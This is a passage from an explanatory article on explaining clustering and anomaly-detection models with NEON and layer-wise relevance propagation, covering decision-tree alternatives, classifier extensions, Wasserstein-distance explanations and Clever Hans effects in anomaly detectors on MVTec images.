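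NEON's loss with 1,000 SCAN clusters is substantial, since a random order of features scored 22.98, almost as much as NEON. Kauffmann and colleagues reply that NEON scores best again with a higher value of γ, which controls how much extra weight the LRP rule for convolutional layers gives to positive contributions. This shows that NEON can work with that many clusters, but they found the better value from the test scores themselves, and the competing methods had no comparable setting to adjust. A user who kept the default γ of 0.1 would have got a poor explanation.

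Another baseline, for k-means only, compares the point with its own centroid and the nearest rival, feature by feature. By the algebra above, this is NEON with an infinite β. NEON scored 1.7 to 4.0 points higher on the five k-means datasets, so taking several rivals into account helps somewhat. With two clusters there is only one rival, so the two methods give the same result.

NEON did less well in an earlier benchmark, in the 2019 version of the paper. On handwritten digits, it did better than two fast methods based on the slope but worse than two slower ones that first search for the nearest point on the cluster boundary. The 2019 paper notes that the test gave the slower methods an advantage, because it replaced pixels with those of the same boundary point.

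For k-means, NEON takes one forward and one backward pass, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of clusters times the number of features. For kernel k-means, it also grows with the square of the number of support vectors per cluster. In that case, NEON is faster than integrated gradients with ten steps only if each cluster has fewer than ten support vectors.

### Decision trees as an alternative

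A decision tree fitted to the cluster labels describes all the clusters at once, with rules such as "age above 60 and blood pressure below 130". *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) evaluates such an explanation by the number of mistakes the tree makes.

Another measure, the price of explainability, compares the compactness of the tree's clusters with that of the original ones. For k-medians, a relative of k-means that uses plain instead of squared distances, the best possible guarantee for k clusters is a factor of 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1)), or about 3.8 for ten clusters. Kulkarni (2026) reports in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* that an AI research agent proved that an algorithm that uses no randomness can achieve this guarantee if the number of clusters or features is fixed.

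Many tree methods need centroids, which some clustering methods, such as spectral clustering, do not provide. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) needs only the cluster labels. It links every pair of points in the same cluster, then chooses the threshold on a single feature that cuts the fewest links relative to the number of links on each side. It repeats this until the tree has the desired number of leaves. CART, a standard method for fitting trees, rewards separating different clusters but does not directly penalize splitting a single cluster.

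Argov and Wagner also measured how well the trees agreed with the original clustering, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Each tree had one leaf per cluster. For spectral clustering of beans with 16 measurements each, SpEx scored 0.743 and CART 0.705. For handwritten digits represented by 512 features from a neural network, SpEx scored 0.282 and CART 0.030. A tree that agrees so little with the clustering cannot explain it. Its thresholds would also mean little to a reader, because the features are abstract. LRP can continue back through the network that produced such features to the pixels.

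Trees have the advantage over NEON when a few thresholds are enough to reproduce the clusters. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, a single threshold reproduced the two k-means clusters exactly. A doctor can remember such a rule and apply it to the next patient, while NEON gives a new list of relevances for each patient. Users can also replace the original clusters with the tree's, which makes the rules correct by definition but usually makes the clusters less compact.

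Argov and Wagner note that trees whose tests combine several features can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly. The boundary between two k-means clusters is such a test, wₖ · x + bₖ > 0, and a neuron in NEON's first layer computes it. Such a tree is as faithful as the neural network, but it loses most of the readability that made trees attractive.

### Extension to classifiers

Bley and colleagues applied the same idea to supervised models. A two-class support vector machine resembles kernel clustering with two clusters, so its neural network starts with linear neurons for pairs of support vectors from opposite classes. It then takes a soft maximum over one class and a soft minimum over the other.

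A nearest-neighbour classifier with five voting neighbours decides by three votes, so it assigns a point to the positive class exactly when the point's third-nearest positive example is closer than its third-nearest negative one. The network again compares pairs of examples, and its pooling layers select the third-ranked value. LRP divides the relevance equally among the neighbours ranked around third place, so that the explanation does not depend on a single example.

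Bley and colleagues also moved the reference point to between the origin, which is the average data point after standardization, and the midpoint of each pair. Intermediate positions worked best in their experiments. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, they place it 80% of the way from the origin to the midpoint. For support vector machines, they place it closer to the midpoint the more nonlinear the model is. NEON's midpoint is therefore a reasonable choice but not always the best one.

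They also avoid computing every pair by splitting the sum over pairs into separate sums over the two classes, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of support vectors. Kernel k-means compares pairs in the same way, so this method should also lift its practical limit of about ten support vectors per cluster.

In one application, Bley and colleagues explained support vector machines that predicted the quality of 4,894 white wines from chemical measurements. A very smooth model gave nearly linear relationships. A more flexible one predicted higher quality at moderate sugar levels in wines with little chloride, while in wines with much chloride, more sugar always lowered the predicted quality. They suggest that sugar may make salty wines taste saltier. The explanations alone cannot confirm this, since they differed between the two models for the same wines.

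## Using the explanations to check a model and its data

If someone has already sorted the data by hand, we can check a clustering by measuring how well it agrees with that sorting. Low agreement may mean that the clusters are bad, or that the model grouped the data in a different but sensible way. Kauffmann and colleagues used NEON to investigate which was true for 20newsgroups, a collection of messages posted to 20 online discussion groups around 1996.

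### Judging clusters by the words behind them

They represented each message by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that encode word meanings, and clustered the messages with kernel k-means. The clusters matched the true groups with an adjusted Rand index of only 32%, where 0% is chance level and 100% is a perfect match. This result is better than it looks, because the same model reached only 45% when they trained it with every message fixed to its true group.

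A reader could not interpret relevances for the 300 numbers. But averaging the word vectors and applying the first layer of the rewritten network are both linear operations, so Kauffmann and colleagues could merge them into one layer that takes the individual words as inputs. This gives each word its own relevance.

They showed the result for four messages. Two were in the same cluster although one came from a Windows group and the other from a group for selling things. The highlighted words included "version", "DOS" and "windows", and both messages were about versions of a program. Grouping them makes sense, even though the index counts it as an error.

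The other two messages also shared a cluster. One discussed the orbit of Mercury and the other argued about morals, and the highlighted words included "Einstein" and "atoms". Kauffmann and colleagues consider this a meaningful similarity too, but the second message mentions atoms only as a comparison. Someone who wanted clusters by topic would call this grouping a mistake, and could see from the highlighted words how it happened. We can't tell from four selected messages how many of the disagreements with the labels are sensible.

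Cluster explanations can also indicate what a neural network has learned. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered the activations of VGG-16 at different positions in a single image and drew a heatmap for each cluster. For a painting of dogs playing poker, clusters from a middle layer corresponded to edges and textures such as fur, and clusters from the last block to objects such as a lamp and the dogs.

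They then compared such heatmaps with the object outlines that come with the PASCAL VOC 2007 photos. NEON matched the outlines better than the other methods, except in the last block, where a version of NetDissect, which learns from labelled concepts, did better. The match was closest in the lower layers, which suggests that colour and texture are better guides to an object's location than more abstract features.

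### Market states and differences between datasets

Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*, applied NEON independently of the Berlin group. They described each trading day from 1992 to 2012 by the 45 correlations between ten industrial sectors over 40 trading days, and used k-means to sort the days into eight market states. For each state, they counted how often each correlation was the most relevant. Of the eight top correlations, one per state, three involved the energy sector and three involved IT. A neural network that received only these eight correlations reproduced 89.5% of the cluster assignments, clearly more than networks that received eight randomly chosen ones. The 89.5% may be inflated because consecutive days share most of their 40-day window, but the networks with random correlations had the same advantage.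 Wand and colleagues suspect that IT matters so much because the period includes the dot-com bubble. They also note that they excluded companies that went bankrupt or merged, which may have carried information about crises.

The same approach can explain why two whole datasets differ. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, start from the Wasserstein distance. It matches the points of one dataset with those of the other so that the total cost of moving them is as small as possible. Finding the best matching takes an iterative search, which has no obvious layers. They run this search first and then treat the matching as fixed. With ordinary distances between points and the common squared version of the cost, what remains is a network with two layers:

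- Distances: zₖₗ = ‖xₖ − yₗ‖
- Pooling: W = √( Σₖₗ γₖₗ · zₖₗ² )

Here γₖₗ is the weight of the match between point k of one dataset and point l of the other. LRP divides W among the pairs in proportion to γₖₗ · zₖₗ², and then divides each pair's share among the features in proportion to their squared differences. Suppose two matched pairs have weight ½ each and differ by (3, 4) and (0, 1). The distance is √13, or 3.61, of which the first feature receives 1.25 and the second 2.36. The network gives the correct distance, but it cannot show how the matching would change if the data were different.

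Naumann and colleagues compared 10,000 faces from each of two datasets, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. They extracted the features with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which let them look for words that matched a difference. One direction in the feature space accounted for about 26% of the distance between the datasets. It reflected a smaller share of young women in Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the matching words included "actresses" at one end and "congressman" at the other. A finer analysis with 100 directions found differences in glasses, tennis equipment and the number of people in the picture. Someone who trains a model on one dataset and uses it on the other would want to know about these differences.

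The propagation rules help more in some settings than in others. In a test that added and removed features, scores for the squared version of the distance ranged from about 1 to 2. On four of the six datasets, the method outperformed a simpler one with the same matching by at most 0.03. Its lead was much larger for versions of the distance that are very sensitive to outliers.

### The Clever Hans effect in anomaly detectors

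The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures by its trainer or other people. A model shows the same effect when it gets right answers by relying on irrelevant features. Ordinary tests do not reveal this because they only measure how often the answers are right, and the model may fail later when those features change.

In their 2020 study, Kauffmann and colleagues searched for the effect in three anomaly detectors: kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and a deep one-class model. They used altered images of handwritten digits and MVTec, a collection of photos of 15 kinds of products and materials. Both come with a record of which pixels are anomalous. For each detector and each kind of image, they calculated:

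Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that a defective product gets a higher anomaly score than a flawless one. Guessing gives 50. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect. It is 100 if the heatmap covers exactly the marked pixels with equal strength, and 0 if the two do not overlap.

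For photos of wood, kernel density estimation had a detection accuracy of 94.7 and a Clever Hans score of 62.6, so its explanation accuracy was 32.1. In Kauffmann and colleagues' example, the defects are small holes, but the heatmap mostly highlights the wood grain. The table lists this case and some of the other high scores on MVTec, with explanation accuracy calculated the same way.

| Detector | Product | Detection | Explanation | Clever Hans score |
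|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Kernel density estimation | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class model | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

These scores are only a rough guide, because subtracting one measure from the other assumes that a point means the same on both scales. Kernel density estimation got a Clever Hans score of 53.7 on zippers, though it was not much better than guessing there. It was often wrong, which is a different problem from being right for the wrong reasons.

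Cosine similarity also depends on the size of the defect. A uniform heatmap scores 10 if the defect covers 1% of the image and 50 if it covers 25%. A heatmap that highlights a quarter of the defect's pixels and nothing else also scores 50, so a perfect detector with such a heatmap would get a Clever Hans score of 50. The Clever Hans score is therefore best used to pick out cases in which someone should look at the heatmaps.

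### Why each type of detector goes wrong

In supervised learning, the Clever Hans effect usually comes from the training data. If most photos of horses carry the same watermark, for example, a classifier may learn to recognise the watermark. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in anomaly detection it comes mainly from the structure of the model, so more data would not remove it.

For kernel density estimation, their argument starts from the fact that distances between random points become more and more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The anomaly score is a soft minimum of the squared distances to the training points. If these distances are nearly equal, no training point stands out as the nearest, and the soft minimum is close to the plain average. This average equals the squared distance to the mean of the training points plus a constant:

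(1/N) · Σⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + (1/N) · Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − x̄‖²

For the points in the earlier example, (0, 0) and (2, 0), the squared distances from (3, 4) are 25 and 17, which average 21. The mean of the two points is (1, 0), at a squared distance of 20, so the constant is 1. In high dimensions, the detector therefore mostly compares a new photo with the average photo. The grain runs differently on every board, so it largely disappears from the average, and a new board differs from the average along all of its grain. A few small holes add little to that difference. The approximation also requires a wide kernel, because a narrow one would still pick out the nearest training point even if it were only slightly closer than the rest.

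The autoencoder has a different weakness. Its training doesn't determine what it produces for an image far from the normal ones, so the differences between the image and its reconstruction may have little to do with the defect. In one photo of a bottle, the autoencoder reconstructed a large contamination in the centre better than fine, normal details near the rim, so the rim received most of the relevance.

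Deep one-class models measure distances between features that a network learned for another task, usually classification. Such a network ignores variations that do not matter for its original task, and some defects may be variations of this kind. In a photo of an open zipper, the deep model responded more to the edge of the fabric against the white background than to the opening.

These explanations are plausible. The three detectors learned from the same photos but had their highest Clever Hans scores on partly different products, which supports the explanations. But Kauffmann and colleagues worked them out from examples after the fact, and did not change a model's structure to see whether the effect changed.

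Kauffmann and colleagues tried to make the three detectors' weaknesses cancel out by averaging their scores, after rescaling each to the same mean and variance. The combined detector had a lower Clever Hans score on average than the deep model, and its heatmaps overlapped more often with the defects, though they were still far from the annotations. The deep model alone still detected defects better than the combination. Its detection accuracy averaged 87.9 over the 15 products, compared with about 63 for each of the other two. Part of the lower Clever Hans score may reflect the loss of accuracy, since a detector that finds fewer defects starts with a lower accuracy to subtract from. They expected the combined detector to cope better with new conditions but did not test this.

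### A detector that depended on fine detail

A later study, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), tested what happens when conditions change. It examined anomaly detectors and image representation models such as CLIP, using another extension of LRP for the representation models. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

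Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector called D2Neighbors. Its anomaly score is a soft minimum of the squared pixel differences between a new photo and the training photos. They kept the five MVTec categories in which its F1 score was above 0.9: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The F1 score is 1 if a detector flags every defective product and no others.

The heatmaps for D2Neighbors mostly highlighted the defects, but they also showed some relevance in the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a "virtual layer" that converts an image into frequencies and back again. Low frequencies describe gradual changes and high frequencies describe fine detail. The layer leaves the anomaly score unchanged, but relevance can be assigned to frequencies as well as pixels.

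This works because the conversion preserves squared distances. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ from a training photo by 3 and 1, which adds 9 + 1 = 10 to the squared distance. These differences are equivalent to a shift of 2 in both pixels plus a contrast of +1 in one and −1 in the other. Of this 10, the shift, a low frequency, accounts for 2² + 2² = 8 and the contrast, a high frequency, for 1² + (−1)² = 2.

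The defects showed up mainly in the middle frequencies. Much of the stray relevance was in the high frequencies and came from features such as text on a capsule, specks on a pill, wood grain and toothbrush bristles. This suggested that D2Neighbors might give different results if the fine detail in the photos changed.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing how they shrank the photos to 224 × 224 pixels. The original method kept single pixels and discarded the rest, which left a lot of noise. The new method reduced this noise by smoothing the images while shrinking them, but the F1 score of D2Neighbors fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. F1 fell most for wood, from 0.93 to 0.67, and hardly changed for pills. Reducing the noise lowered all the anomaly scores, so more defective products stayed below the threshold.

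As a remedy, they put a blurring layer in front of the detector and retrained it. They ran the same tests on two variants of D2Neighbors and on PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector. PatchCore uses a pretrained neural network to compare small patches of a photo with stored patches from normal photos, and scores the photo by its most unusual patch.

| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | Original resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
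|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The two variants change only the distance and keep the photos the same, which is the kind of test that was missing in 2020. The F1 score fell further with absolute differences, which give more weight to many small deviations across the image, than with fourth powers, where the largest deviations dominate. So the structure of the model affects how vulnerable it is. Bley and colleagues found that design choices had a similar influence on kernel models of molecules, which relied on distant pairs of atoms with one encoding of the molecule and on close pairs with another.

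### Whether the explanation is at fault

When a heatmap misses a defect, the model may have used the wrong pixels, or the heatmap may misrepresent what the model did. The Clever Hans score in the 2020 study cannot fully separate the two, because it depends on the heatmaps. A misleading heatmap is least likely for kernel density estimation, whose anomaly score consists of pixel differences that the heatmap only divides up. For the autoencoder, the rules don't account for how the reconstruction depends on the input, and for the deep model, relevance passes through many layers of the type that Sixt and Landgraf criticised. The three highest Clever Hans scores in the table all belong to these two models, so the highest scores are also the least certain.

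The resizing test is stronger evidence because it does not use the heatmaps. The frequency analysis suggested that D2Neighbors was sensitive to fine detail, and removing fine detail did lower its scores and make it miss defects. If the sensitivity had been only an artifact of the explanation, resizing would probably not have had these effects.

However, the test does not show that D2Neighbors originally found the defects because of the noise. Flawless products have grain, text and bristles too. If the noise adds about the same amount to every anomaly score, it does not help to tell good products from bad ones, but removing it still pushes defective products below a fixed threshold. The blur results suggest this, because D2Neighbors did slightly better without the high frequencies even on the original photos, with an F1 score of 0.94 instead of 0.92. The area under the ROC curve, which does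 not depend on a threshold, could test this explanation, but the preprint gives only F1 scores and the share of missed defects. Setting a new threshold might also have restored some of the lost performance. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to fix the model itself, because otherwise someone would have to repeat such adjustments for each new use.

The blur layer's success confirms that high frequencies caused the drop, but it is weaker evidence that the individual heatmaps are right. Blurring makes photos from the two resizing methods look almost the same, so it would protect nearly any detector against a change in resizing method.

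The cause is less clear for PatchCore because Kauffmann and colleagues computed explanations only for D2Neighbors. About three quarters of PatchCore's average loss came from toothbrushes, where its F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that smoothing weakened the thin, bent bristles that were the actual defects. If so, PatchCore had relied on the right feature and smoothing made it harder to detect, which is not a Clever Hans effect. Yet the blur layer, which also weakens thin bristles, raised the score for toothbrushes to 0.98. Kauffmann and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network processes blurred images better, but they did not test this.

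Blurring did little or no harm in these five categories because most of the defects were visible in the middle frequencies. On a production line where the typical defect is a hairline crack, blurring could erase the cracks.
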